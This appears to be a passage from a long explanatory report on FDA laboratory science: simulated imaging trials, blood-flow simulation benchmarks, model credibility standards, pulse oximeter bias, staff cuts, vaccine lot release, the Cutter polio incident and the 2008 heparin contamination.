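Badano and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. Simulated patients do not move, so tiny deposits may have looked sharper than they would in a clinic. The human trial also used a broader definition, counting any lesion that contained calcium. VICTRE used only one mass design and one cluster design, and left out lesion types that made up 15 percent of those in the human trial. Its readers also had an easier task because, according to *In silico imaging clinical trials*, they knew the target's shape and location in advance, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole breast.

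VICTRE therefore showed that a simulation can get the direction and rough size of an overall result right for one pair of imaging methods, but not that it would be right about a new machine or about whether better detection helps patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (2024) describes a human trial, still under way at the time, comparing the two methods in more than 100,000 women. That trial needs real patients because simulated ones have no later health to follow.

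### Twenty-eight simulations of one nozzle

Pumps and other devices that handle blood can tear red blood cells if the flow pulls on the cells too hard. To find where this could happen, engineers use computational fluid dynamics, which divides the space inside a device into small volumes and calculates the flow through each. Malinauskas et al. (2017) describe how FDA tested whether these calculations were good enough to support a claim of safety.

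FDA started with a nozzle, about the simplest device possible. Fluid enters a tube, passes through a throat 4 millimeters wide, and comes out into a wider tube. Twenty-eight groups simulated the nozzle at up to five flow rates. Three laboratories built transparent copies, added tiny fluorescent particles to the fluid, and measured the fluid's speed by tracking the particles with a laser and camera.

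The laboratories' results agreed to within 10 percent when the flow was smooth or fully turbulent, but less closely when it was changing from one to the other. The simulations were generally reasonably accurate along the center of the entrance and throat. They were badly wrong just past the throat, where the fluid jets into the wider tube and some of it flows backward. These regions matter for safety because the flow there can damage blood cells and let blood linger and clot.

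The benchmark also provided no way to check the groups' predictions of blood damage. Almost no damage occurred at the flow rates the groups had simulated, so the laboratories tested blood at higher rates, for which there were no predictions.

FDA corrected this with a second benchmark, a simple blood pump. It received 24 simulations, only eight of which predicted blood damage. *Comparison of Interlaboratory Computational Simulations of Flow and Blood Damage*, by Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues, reports that no group predicted both pressure and velocity accurately at all six settings. One group predicted the blood damage correctly at every setting despite getting the pressure and velocity wrong. Its errors presumably canceled out, and there is no reason to expect the same in another pump.

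Ponnaluri and colleagues also found that accuracy in predicting velocity did not depend strongly on the turbulence model or the fineness of the grid. FDA therefore couldn't solve the problem by telling companies which settings to use. A reviewer has to ask for measurements from a similar device under similar conditions and check the intermediate quantities as well as the final answer. The measurements have limits too, since the standard deviation of blood damage at a single setting in the pump tests ranged from 58 to 133 percent of the average.

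Several other engineering groups have used the nozzle benchmark data to improve their own software, and *Experimental Validation of Large Eddy Simulation as a Benchmark* (2025), on a magnetically levitated blood pump, still cites FDA's studies. This use is voluntary, since FDA doesn't require companies to simulate blood flow.

### How much proof a model needs

The benchmarks contributed to an FDA guidance on how companies should report simulations. FDA and industry also worked together on V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on that standard.

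"V&V" stands for verification, which checks whether the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks whether its results match the real world. A group's software could have passed verification on the nozzle and still given wrong results if its equations described turbulence badly.

FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024) uses the example of a metal implant that might crack after repeated loading. The company first asks whether the implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst loading it is likely to undergo, since asking whether it is safe would be too broad. The company then states the model's role, which is to calculate the strain in the metal for use alongside fatigue tests on real implants.

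The company then rates the risk of relying on the model, based on how much the model influences the decision and what happens to the patient if the decision is wrong. Physical tests also inform the decision, so the model's influence might be medium. If a fracture could kill the patient, the consequence is high, and the company might rate the overall risk as medium to high. It would then need to check the model against several implants, or a statistically meaningful number, rather than just one. If the simulation were the only evidence, the company would need stronger proof. FDA recommends that companies show it this plan before doing the tests.

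How much error is acceptable also depends on how close the device is to failure. Suppose the metal can survive a repeated strain of 0.40 percent, and tests show that the model may be wrong by 0.05 percentage points. If the model predicts 0.20 percent for one design, the true strain could be 0.25 percent, which is still safe. If it predicts 0.37 percent for another, the true strain could be 0.42 percent, and the implant may crack.

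*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (Hariharan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to the nozzle. It compared the model's error with the gap between the predicted stress and the stress that damages blood cells. The model was acceptable at a flow of roughly 2 liters a minute, where the stresses were far enough below the damaging level, but not at roughly 4 liters a minute, where some came too close to it. More measurements or less uncertainty could have fixed this, possibly without changing the model.

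V&V 40 is written mainly for models that companies check against laboratory tests. The 2023 guidance also covers comparisons with animals, patients and whole populations, so it could apply to a simulated trial like VICTRE. But it does not specify how much evidence any particular product needs. Rating the risk takes judgment, and companies have an interest in rating it low, so reviewers still need to know enough about modelling to challenge the rating. In May 2024 FDA added to its catalog a step-by-step tool for assessing models built for individual patients, which should make some of these judgments more uniform.

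### Pulse oximeters

CDRH's expertise did not prevent a serious problem with the pulse oximeter, a much simpler device. It clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and researchers had reported since at least 1990 that the devices could be less accurate in Black patients.

FDA knew that skin color might matter. Its 2013 guidance recommended that companies test an oximeter on at least ten people, and that at least two of them, or 15 percent if that was more, have dark skin. Two people are too few to measure an error in a group. The guidance also judged accuracy by an average across everyone tested, which should be no more than 3 percentage points for an ordinary finger clip. The average was a root mean square, found by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square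 root. Suppose the device is typically wrong by 1.5 points in eight light-skinned volunteers and by 4 points in two dark-skinned ones. The combined error is

√[(8 × 1.5² + 2 × 4²) ÷ 10] ≈ 2.2 points

The device passes, even though its error in the dark-skinned volunteers is well over the limit.

In December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Sjoding and colleagues published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood tests in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92 to 96 percent, the blood test showed less than 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from white patients. Doctors relying on the device could have sent home patients who needed oxygen.

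FDA issued a safety warning about pulse oximeters in February 2021, but it did not propose much stricter testing until January 2025, when draft guidance called for at least 150 participants and more careful measurement of skin tone. As with gene therapy at CBER, having laboratories was not enough to keep FDA current. The relevant science had been in journals for decades, and university doctors found the extent of the problem by using ordinary hospital records. More laboratory research at FDA might have helped, but the agency could have asked for more dark-skinned volunteers, and for separate results for them, without it.

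### AI devices and the staff cuts

A test of an AI-enabled device can hide the same kind of error, since a program that looks for tumors may do well on average but badly in women with very dense breasts. The human trial that VICTRE copied included only 21 women with extremely dense breasts, five of whom had cancer. VICTRE had 286 simulated patients with extremely dense breasts, and the scientists could have added more by running more simulations.

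Outside researchers have begun to use VICTRE's software in this way. *In Silico Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Dataset for the Comparative Analysis* (2025) used it to create images for comparing AI models that outline tumors. Researchers know exactly where a simulated tumor ends, while experts may disagree about the boundary in a real image. However, a model may learn quirks of the simulator and do worse on real patients. The paper also calls the software "FDA-cleared," which seems to be a misunderstanding. FDA clears devices for sale, and publishing a research tool doesn't mean that the agency will accept every use of it.

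The 2023 guidance does not cover standalone machine learning, so FDA needs people who can develop other ways to evaluate these products. It lost many such people in February 2025, when the Trump administration fired recently hired staff. A lawyer quoted by Eglovitch (2025), in *Experts*, said CDRH had lost about 200 people. A CDRH employee told BioPharma Dive that OSEL had lost nearly a quarter of its staff, and an AI expert there estimated that about half of their division had gone. Radiology Business' *Imaging industry lobbying group criticizes FDA staffing cuts* cited a report that the firings included 10 of the 40 reviewers of imaging devices and 40 people on a team tied to AI research. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, objected to the cuts, and some drug companies had similarly worried about losing CBER's expertise.

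Firing the newest employees was especially damaging in AI, where CDRH had recently been hiring. Within about a week, FDA began calling some people back. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* cited a plan to rehire about 300 across the agency, so the early figures overstate the lasting loss. Another round of layoffs in April cut about 200 more people from CDRH, but Citeline's *Staff Cuts At CDRH Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* reported that most were not reviewers. Soon afterwards, FDA asked for $118.2 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026* budget request to sustain device review and research.

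A year later, the effects were still hard to measure. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that FDA as a whole had lost about 21 percent of its workforce between September 2024 and January 2026, but CDRH's annual report left out its usual staff count. The center authorized 124 new devices in 2025, about as many as in 2024, and said it was on track to meet its review deadlines. Lawyers and consultants were less satisfied. One said that FDA had advised a client on how to analyze an AI product's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. Others described deficiency letters with too little detail for the company to respond properly.

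These complaints come from people who are paid to deal with FDA's demands, and the loss of reviewers and managers could explain them as well as the loss of laboratory staff could. But a reviewer with nobody to consult can still finish on time. Replacing the lost knowledge will be slow in any case. Sean Boyd, a former CDRH office director, told MedTech Dive that training a new reviewer takes two to three years.

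## Government release of vaccine batches and reference standards

CBER's laboratories also check products the center has already approved. Manufacturers of many vaccines and blood products may not distribute a batch, or lot, until FDA has cleared it, a rule known as lot release. Because much of this work is routine, it is less likely to support the claim that laboratory work keeps a regulator's staff current.

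### Why FDA checks biologics batch by batch

Most drugs are chemicals with a known structure, so a manufacturer can make the same molecule every time and confirm that it has done so. FDA normally leaves the testing of each batch to the company. Kusinitz and colleagues explain that a biologic is often a complex mixture, made with living cells, viruses or bacteria, that chemists generally can't analyze as easily. Batches from the same factory may differ in strength, or one may contain a live microbe that another doesn't.

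Congress passed the Biologics Control Act of 1902 because contaminated products had killed more than two dozen children the year before (Coleman, 2017, *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*). Commercial manufacturers wanted the law because they expected federal licensing to drive out careless competitors and help keep state and local health departments from making more of these products themselves.

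### From the factory to release

FDA sets up lot release while it is reviewing the application. The center and the company agree on which tests the company will report for every lot and what results are acceptable. The report of those results is called a protocol. According to FDA's *CBER's Lot Release System*, a training presentation from about 2010, and FDA's *Lot Release*, each lot then goes through the same steps:

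1. The company finishes making the lot and tests it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), it must consider every result, unless it can establish that a test was invalid for reasons unrelated to the product. A company therefore can't simply repeat a failed test until the lot passes.
2. The company sends CBER the protocol and, in most cases, samples of the lot.
3. CBER sends each part of the protocol to a specialist. A protocol may cover six to ten tests, for example of sterility, preservative or heavy metals.
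4. The specialist consults a testing plan for that product to decide whether to repeat the test in CBER's own laboratory. The plan reflects the product's risk and CBER's expertise and resources. CBER reviews every protocol but does not test every lot.
5. If everything is acceptable, CBER notifies the company that it may distribute the lot. If not, CBER asks for an explanation or a correction.

FDA tries to finish within 30 business days of receiving a complete submission, but the law sets no deadline. A sterility test alone can take 14 days. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, CBER saved time by accepting samples before companies had finished their own tests, so both could test at once. It could not accept a foreign regulator's release in place of its own, because its regulations did not allow it to delegate the decision.

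CBER released 5,793 lots of approved products in fiscal year 2008. More recent totals are hard to find, and FDA's presentation does not give the number of lots CBER tested or rejected. Without those figures, nobody outside the agency can calculate how often a repeat test finds a bad lot.

A company with a good record can ask to move a product to "surveillance," under which it still sends in protocols and samples periodically but doesn't have to wait for clearance. In a 1993 notice, FDA asked for evidence of consistent quality from lot to lot and for inspections that found the company in compliance. According to the presentation, a couple of hundred lots without problems might be enough, but companies had applied for only a handful of products. In December 1995 FDA exempted whole classes of well-understood biotechnology products, including monoclonal antibodies. It can reverse an exemption,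 as it did when CBER put one product back on lot release for a couple of years because the manufacturer had trouble controlling its moisture.

### Turning a biological test into a number

Some of these tests measure potency by the product's effect on animals or cells. Because animals and cells vary, an unchanged vaccine might seem strong in one test and weak in another. A reference standard largely solves this problem because the laboratory tests it alongside the sample, and anything that makes the animals or cells more or less sensitive affects both.

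Suppose the standard has an agreed value of 100 units per milliliter. A technician dilutes it 1:50, leaving 2 units in each milliliter, and finds that the sample has the same effect when diluted 1:40. The diluted sample must also contain 2 units per milliliter, so the undiluted sample contains 40 × 2 = 80. In general,

potency of sample = potency of standard × (dilution of sample ÷ dilution of standard)

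If the cells are half as sensitive on another day, the technician needs stronger solutions to get the same effect, and the matching dilutions are 1:25 for the standard and 1:20 for the sample. The answer is still 100 × 20 ÷ 25 = 80 units.

The calculation assumes that the sample behaves like a weaker or stronger version of the standard. The technician can check this by comparing the two at several levels of response. Suppose a 1:40 dilution of the sample matched a 1:50 dilution of the standard, but at a stronger response, a 1:10 dilution of the sample matched a 1:20 dilution of the standard. The two estimates would be 80 and 50 units. The sample would then differ from the standard in more than strength, and no single number would describe its potency.

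A reference standard also needs an assigned value. To set it, CBER typically has several laboratories measure the same material, as it did for the standards used to check blood-screening tests for dengue and chikungunya viruses. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted CBER's Zika standard. A unit of potency is a convention, so clinical evidence has to show how many units protect a patient.

### New influenza reagents every year

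Influenza viruses change so quickly that the standards for testing the vaccine become outdated. Each new strain may need its own reference antigen, which contains a known amount of the virus's main surface protein, and antiserum, which contains antibodies to that protein. In the usual test, a technician mixes the antiserum into a gel and puts vaccine into small wells cut in it. The protein spreads outward and forms a visible ring where it meets the antibodies. More protein makes a larger ring, so the technician can work out the amount in the vaccine by comparing its rings with the reference antigen's.

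The work begins once experts have chosen the strains, and manufacturers need the results within months. In 2026 FDA's vaccine advisers met on March 12 to consider WHO's recommendations for the next northern winter. For the H1N1 part of the vaccine, WHO had kept the strain it chose for the southern hemisphere, and *Candidate Vaccine Strains and Potency Reagents* (Joshi, 2026) listed reagents already available from CBER and from British and Australian laboratories. WHO had changed the H3N2 and B strains, so CBER planned to prepare and calibrate new reference antigens with the manufacturers as needed. Manufacturers who grow their vaccine in eggs did not expect to have a suitable virus for the B strain until mid-March, according to *Influenza Vaccine Manufacturing Industry Perspective* (Taylor, 2026).

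Taylor works for the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus and was presenting for the industry, which listed timely supply of these reagents among the conditions for a successful season. The reagents had arrived on time for the 2025–26 season, when companies distributed about 135 million doses in the United States by late January. Laboratories in different countries share the work of supplying reagents, and EMA's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* allows manufacturers to use CBER's reagents in Europe. But the Australian regulator, the TGA, announced that it would stop routinely making egg-based reference materials after the southern hemisphere's 2026 season, so manufacturers that use eggs will have one fewer regular supplier.

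Making reference standards is a better reason to have government laboratories than most of the repeat testing. Competing companies need to measure their vaccines against the same material, and someone has to remake it whenever the virus changes. This can also require original research, as CBER found when its usual method failed for H7N9.

### The Cutter incident

The worst failure of batch control in the United States happened in 1955, when CBER's predecessor was the Laboratory of Biologics Control at NIH. Jonas Salk had developed a vaccine from poliovirus inactivated with formaldehyde. Properly inactivated virus could not infect anyone but would still prompt the body to make antibodies.

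Government testing worked well at first. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the vaccine, was preparing a large field trial in 1954 and agreed to use no vaccine until the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government laboratory had all tested it for safety. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots failed the government's tests, and another two failed the manufacturers' tests, because they contained live virus. The foundation's advisers delayed the trial for four weeks while the laboratories tested more lots. The trial then used vaccine from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories of California had also made vaccine that passed, but the foundation did not use it.

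Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, began testing samples from Cutter that August and continued through November. Three of the six samples paralyzed monkeys. The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020) recounts that a colleague who saw the monkeys assumed they had received poliovirus, and Eddy had to explain that they had received the vaccine. She reported the results to William Workman, the head of the laboratory. According to Paul Offit, a historian of the incident whom the newspaper cites, Workman never told the committee that advised on licensing.

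Much of this account comes from later sources. Eddy discussed the affair in a 1986 interview, and the National Library of Medicine's *Eddy, Bernice, Dec. 4, 1986* lists "holding back her polio vaccine research" among the topics. The Public Health Service's 1955 calendar of events covers plant inspections and meetings from those months but does not mention her result. The omission fits Offit's account, although an agency under criticism might have left out the result even if more people had known about it.

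Field trial results announced on April 12, 1955, showed that the vaccine worked. Expert advisers met the same day and unanimously recommended licensing, and the government licensed six manufacturers. Within a day or so, the laboratory had released 13 lots, including four from Cutter. It could act quickly because companies had been submitting protocols and samples since January. But it released most lots after reading the protocols. It had finished its own tissue culture tests, which check for live virus in cells, on only about half of them, and monkey tests on six.

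On April 25 the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralyzed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five more reports came from California the next day. On April 27 the surgeon general asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. On May 7 the surgeon general recommended suspending all polio vaccination until scientists had inspected every manufacturer.

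By May 21, 69 of the about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine had polio, and 59 of the 69 were paralyzed. That was 17 cases per 100,000 people, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 among those who had received other companies' vaccine. Of the 55 paralyzed patients with complete records, 43 had first become paralyzed in the limb that received the injection. Another 35 cases were in parents and siblings of children vaccinated with Cutter's product. The count continued to rise, and some of the children died. A later Public Health Service investigation, reported in Time's *Cutter Verdict*, linked at least 103 cases to six of Cutter's 17 lots and found live virus in three of those six.

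The investigators blamed inadequate inactivation of the virus and "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests. One weakness was the small size of the sample. If a lot contains one live virus particle per liter, spread at random, and the laboratory tests a quarter of a liter, the chance of finding nothing is *e*^(−0.25), or about 78 percent. Yet a 100-liter lot would contain about 100 live particles, distributed among 100,000 one-milliliter doses.

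The protocols also covered only the lots a company wanted to sell, so the government laboratory didn't know how many others the company had thrown away. If a company made 30 lots, discarded ten because they contained live virus, and submitted the 20 that passed, the reviewer would see a perfect record, even though a third of the lots had failed and the test had probably missed live virus in some of the 20. In May, the government asked all six manufacturers for their full records and learned that live virus had often survived longer than the theory of inactivation predicted.

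Eddy's result could have exposed this problem five months before licensing if it had reached the licensing committee. The lots she tested may not have been the ones Cutter sold, but they showed that its process could leave live virus in the vaccine. The monkey test was less sensitive than tissue culture, so a vaccine that paralyzed monkeys probably contained a good deal of live virus. With so many parents waiting for a vaccine, the committee might have ignored the warning. But I think it would probably have at least held back Cutter's vaccine, because the foundation's advisers had delayed the field trial a few months earlier on similar evidence.

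The government then required more safety tests with more uniform sampling, and sent a scientist to each manufacturer's plant. It also moved biologics control from an NIH research institute, where much of the research had little to do with regulation, to a new Division of Biologics Standards. The Public Health Service expected the change to give its scientists a clearer mandate to study problems with biologics. This was an early attempt to keep research from drifting away from regulation. According to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, manufacturers now have to provide a full production history before FDA licenses a vaccine.

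### Weak influenza vaccine in the 1960s

The new division also had trouble using test results. *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*, a 1972 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that 130 of the 221 lots of influenza vaccine the division released from 1966 to 1968 were weaker than its standard required. For 115 of those lots, the manufacturer's results showed the shortfall, so the division could have caught it by comparing the protocol with the standard.

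The other 15 lots passed the manufacturer's tests but failed the government's. A 1962 memorandum had told staff that their potency tests were for checking whether companies could perform the test properly, not for deciding whether to release a lot. Eddy's finding had gone no further than one manager, but in this case the division had deliberately excluded its laboratory results from release decisions.

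The division had some reason to distrust the potency test results. The test involved vaccinating mice, infecting them with influenza and comparing their survival with that of mice given a reference vaccine. For one lot in 1967, the manufacturer measured the three strains at 100, 171 and 149 percent of the reference, while the government laboratory measured them at 0.8, 15 and 12 percent. A reference standard can correct for mice that are more or less sensitive than usual, but not for chance differences between groups of mice that are large enough to overwhelm the result.

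Most of the lots that had tested weak probably were weak. The laboratory chief later retested 55 of them by a more reliable method, which measured how well the virus clumped red blood cells, and 48 still failed. GAO recommended that the division reject any lot that failed either the manufacturer's test or the division's.

### What staff learn from routine testing

FDA's training presentation describes lot release as a good way to keep up with what manufacturers are doing. A company may change its equipment, move to a larger factory or adopt a new test method years after approval. The people who read its protocols will notice some of these, and CBER can request samples from lots made after a major change. When the company and CBER get different results, their scientists sometimes visit each other's laboratories to find out why.

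The argument against repeating manufacturers' tests dates from soon after the Cutter incident. In its 1955 report, the Public Health Service decided not to emphasize such repetition because it "adds little to the safety factor." It preferred to watch production and to study the tests themselves, since nobody yet knew how long to observe a tissue culture or how to make the monkey test more sensitive. Once such questions are answered, a scientist who runs the same validated test on lot after lot learns very little about biology, and even less about upcoming gene therapies.

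Both sides are partly right because lot release combines different kinds of work. Reading protocols keeps staff informed about approved products and takes little laboratory time, although someone who has run a test will probably read its results more critically. Making influenza standards keeps scientists in practice at solving new problems. Repeating mature tests maintains staff's ability to run them. That ability matters in an emergency, but it is a narrow expertise. The 1995 exemption removed some of the more modern products from lot release, so the routine work gives staff less contact with newer technology than with older vaccines and blood products.

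Repeat tests could be worthwhile for safety even if they rarely find a bad lot. If 3 of the about 6,000 lots that CBER handles in a year were bad and it tested a fifth of all lots at random, it would test a bad lot about once every 20 months, but that lot might contain vaccine for hundreds of thousands of children. Companies may also be more careful about what they submit if they know that FDA might check. GAO found that manufacturers submitted only one weak lot of influenza vaccine in 1969 and 1970, after years of submitting many. Stricter enforcement may not have been the reason, because the division had also changed the potency test and lowered the standard to 75 percent of the reference vaccine in 1969 and 80 percent in 1970.

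The COVID-19 pandemic may have provided better evidence. FDA's *Updated Instructions for Submitting Lot Release Samples and Protocols for CBER-regulated Products* (2020) announced that CBER would pause some lot release activities and stop receiving physical samples at its main campus from March 23. FDA could compare complaint and recall rates for lots released during the pause with those for earlier lots of the same products. If CBER repeated far fewer tests during the pause and the rates were similar, it could probably move some testing staff to other work.

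## The contaminated heparin of 2008

Lot release does not cover ordinary drugs such as heparin, which prevents blood clots. In the winter of 2007–08, hundreds of American patients had severe reactions to heparin that had passed the official tests. The companies had looked for the cause and found nothing, so the case is a good test of whether government laboratories can find what companies miss.

### From pig intestines to Baxter's vials

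Doctors give heparin before dialysis and many heart operations. Most of the American supply comes from pig intestines, and GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) describes how it got from Chinese farms to American hospitals. Small village workshops processed the intestines into crude heparin, and consolidators bought batches from many workshops and mixed them. Manufacturers then refined the mixture into the drug's active ingredient. Baxter, which sold about half of the heparin used in the United States, got this ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, a company with plants in Wisconsin and China. By then it was hard to trace a vial back to the workshops that had made its crude heparin.

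Someone in this supply chain added a cheaper substance. FDA's investigators believed that Chinese makers of crude heparin did it to cut costs. The number of pig farmers in China had fallen by 40 percent in five years. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* later found evidence that the adulteration happened during the first steps of production. Chinese officials denied that it had happened in China and refused FDA's request to investigate there. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012), nobody had yet identified the culprits.

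### From the first reactions to an answer

The reactions began in November 2007, mostly in dialysis patients. FDA learned of them on January 4, 2008, and investigators at first suspected a medical device. On January 9 the CDC told FDA that Baxter's heparin might be responsible, and on January 17 Baxter recalled nine lots.

Reports kept coming in, and by early February Baxter wanted to recall almost all of its heparin. FDA asked it to wait because the only other large supplier, APP Pharmaceuticals, could not yet make enough for the whole country, and a shortage would also have put patients at risk. FDA advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to give the lowest dose they could, slowly, and to watch the patient closely. Baxter issued the wider recall on February 29. If FDA had already had a test that could identify contaminated lots, Baxter might have been able to recall only those lots,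 and sooner.

FDA had a preliminary test by late February. The agency worked out the type of contaminant on March 5 and published screening methods the next day, giving companies a usable test 57 days after the CDC's warning about Baxter. On March 17, FDA identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS).

This was quick for an unknown contaminant in a complicated natural product. But when companies tested samples they had kept, they found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006. It had been in the supply for about a year and a half before patients' reactions, rather than a laboratory test, revealed the problem.

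### How the contaminant passed the official tests

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), an independent organization, publishes the tests of identity, strength and purity, known as pharmacopoeial tests, that marketed drugs must pass. The main test for heparin measured how well a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that this test was based on the mistaken assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker than pure heparin and so would fail.

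OSCS slows clotting, as heparin does, so it lowers a batch's measured potency less than an inert contaminant would. It is a chemically altered form of chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance that people take for arthritis. To use invented numbers, if pure heparin measures 150 units per milligram, OSCS measures 100, and the pass mark is 140, then a batch that is one-fifth OSCS measures 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140 and passes.

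| Batch | Clotting test | Test specific to heparin |
|---|---|---|
| Pure heparin | 150 | 150 |
| One-fifth inert filler | 120 | 120 |
| One-fifth imitation | 140 | 120 |

The last column shows an ideal test, one that responds only to the way heparin itself prevents clots. Heparin attaches to antithrombin, a blood protein, and together they block two of the enzymes that form clots. The imitation adds nothing to the result of a test that measures this directly.

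Heparin's chemistry also made OSCS harder to spot. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes the drug as a mixture of sugar chains that vary in length and in the pattern of their sulfate groups. Even pure heparin has no single structure to compare a sample with, and it normally contains small amounts of related compounds.

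A government laboratory that only repeated the clotting test would have passed the same batches. Repeat testing, which makes up much of lot release, can catch a company that does a test badly or lies about the result, but it cannot catch a fault in the test itself.

### What better instruments showed

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives information about how the atoms in a molecule are arranged. A chemist places the sample in a strong magnetic field and exposes it to radio waves. Hydrogen atoms respond at slightly different frequencies depending on the atoms around them, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks. Heparin and OSCS both contain an acetyl group, a small cluster of atoms whose peak is at 2.05 on the standard scale in heparin and at about 2.15 in OSCS. According to Szajek and colleagues, a properly validated NMR test can detect as little as 0.25 percent OSCS in a sample.

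Capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by applying a voltage across a very thin tube of liquid. Molecules with different charges and sizes reach the detector at different times. The main repeating unit of OSCS has four sulfate groups, each with a negative charge, while heparin's most common unit has three, so the contaminant appears as a separate peak.

An extra peak shows that a contaminant is present but doesn't identify it exactly. The scientists compared batches that had caused reactions with normal heparin and worked out the contaminant's structure in detail. They then made oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) from ordinary chondroitin sulfate and found that it matched the contaminant.

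### Linking it to the reactions

The contaminant might still have been harmless, and something else in the same batches might have made patients ill. Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008), in *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events*, tested this possibility using suspect and normal lots from FDA. The screeners did not know which lots were which. This precaution was worthwhile because Kishimoto worked for Momenta Pharmaceuticals, which had its own heparin product under review at FDA.

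HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System* reported that all 13 suspect lots contained OSCS and set off reactions in human plasma that release bradykinin, which widens blood vessels. Synthetic OSCS did the same, which is stronger evidence that OSCS was responsible because the synthetic version contained nothing else from the bad batches. The Hospitalist reported that contaminated heparin also generated C5a, a protein involved in inflammation, at 5 and 50 micrograms per milliliter but not significantly at 500, so a test at only the highest concentration would have missed this effect.

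The researchers also infused contaminated heparin and synthetic OSCS into pigs. According to *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate*, which summarizes this and later work in pigs and rats, OSCS caused a marked fall in blood pressure, and a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented it. These findings provided a plausible mechanism for the low blood pressure doctors had seen in patients.

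CDC researchers compared 21 dialysis centers that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found that the reactions were associated with Baxter's heparin. The Saudi drug regulator, the SFDA (2008), reproduced some of the study's figures. Of 130 reactions for which the researchers had information on the heparin lot, 128 occurred at a center that had contaminated heparin on the premises. A center could have had both contaminated and uncontaminated lots, however, so these patients had not necessarily received contaminated heparin. The researchers knew exactly which lot the patient had received in 54 cases, and the lot was contaminated in 52 of them.

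### Who identified it

Sources differ on who identified the contaminant. MIT News credited an international team led by MIT's Ram Sasisekharan. A scientific review summarized by the American Society of Hirudotherapy, a leech-therapy group, credited a group of academic and government laboratories led by FDA, and added that Baxter had identified the contaminant independently. Szajek and colleagues, who include employees of FDA, USP and Baxter, name FDA, MIT, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Ronzoni Institute in Milan.

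CDER's main drug-testing laboratory, the Division of Pharmaceutical Analysis in St. Louis, was at the center of FDA's work. (DOGE said in 2025 that it was canceling this laboratory's lease.) But FDA officials told GAO that the agency "lacked the necessary instrumentation and expertise" to identify the contaminant and develop tests for it. In early February, FDA began working with three outside scientists. Two were at a university that FDA had hired to test samples, partly because it was close to the St. Louis laboratory and had more advanced instruments.

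Two heparin specialists joined later in the month as unpaid volunteers. One of them brought in an Italian research institute and a drug company, which assigned about 30 of its staff to the problem for periods of a few weeks to three months. BioCentury's *GAO reviews FDA actions during heparin crisis* names the company as Momenta.

Scientists outside FDA therefore seem to have mainly worked out the detailed chemical structure. The agency's staff collected heparin lots from different companies and knew which lots had made patients ill. They also had a preliminary test before the two volunteers had done much work, although the first three outside scientists may have helped with it. CDER's chemists knew whom to ask for help, and officials were confident that they could judge the answers themselves. The 1997 subcommittee had a similar role in mind for in-house scientists. An agency with no chemists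 could still have hired the university, but it would have had to trust the results without being able to judge them.

Both volunteers who helped FDA were paid consultants to companies involved in the contamination, and one was a founder, director and part owner of the company whose application was pending. CDER did not consult FDA's ethics officials about these ties. FDA officials said there had been no time to do so, and that the help had not affected their decision to approve that company's product in July 2010. GAO found no evidence that FDA had weighed the conflict before accepting the help. FDA issued rules for such cases in October 2010.

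Baxter's independent discovery suggests that a company could have found the answer without FDA, but Baxter had no authority over its competitors. FDA could examine every company's heparin, and it needed to because APP's main supplier had been linked to contamination in other countries. FDA investigated that supplier and concluded that the heparin APP was selling in the United States was clean.

### How many people died

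By late April 2008, 81 American deaths had been blamed on the heparin, according to MIT News. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 deaths in North America, and *Heparin Mimetics* cites 246 recorded deaths among patients who received heparin during the period. None of these counts is limited to deaths that the contaminant is known to have caused.

FDA analyzed 94 reports of deaths and rated how likely heparin was to have caused each one. It judged only three "probable or likely," and it did not know whether the heparin in those three cases was contaminated. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. FDA knew that five of the patients had received contaminated heparin. It rated two of their deaths as possibly due to heparin and the other three as unlikely or impossible to assess. Many of the patients were already very ill.

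Harm clearly did increase, however. FDA received reports of 176 adverse events that took place in February 2008, compared with 13 in February 2007 and 7 in February 2009. Publicity may account for some of the extra reports, but probably not most.

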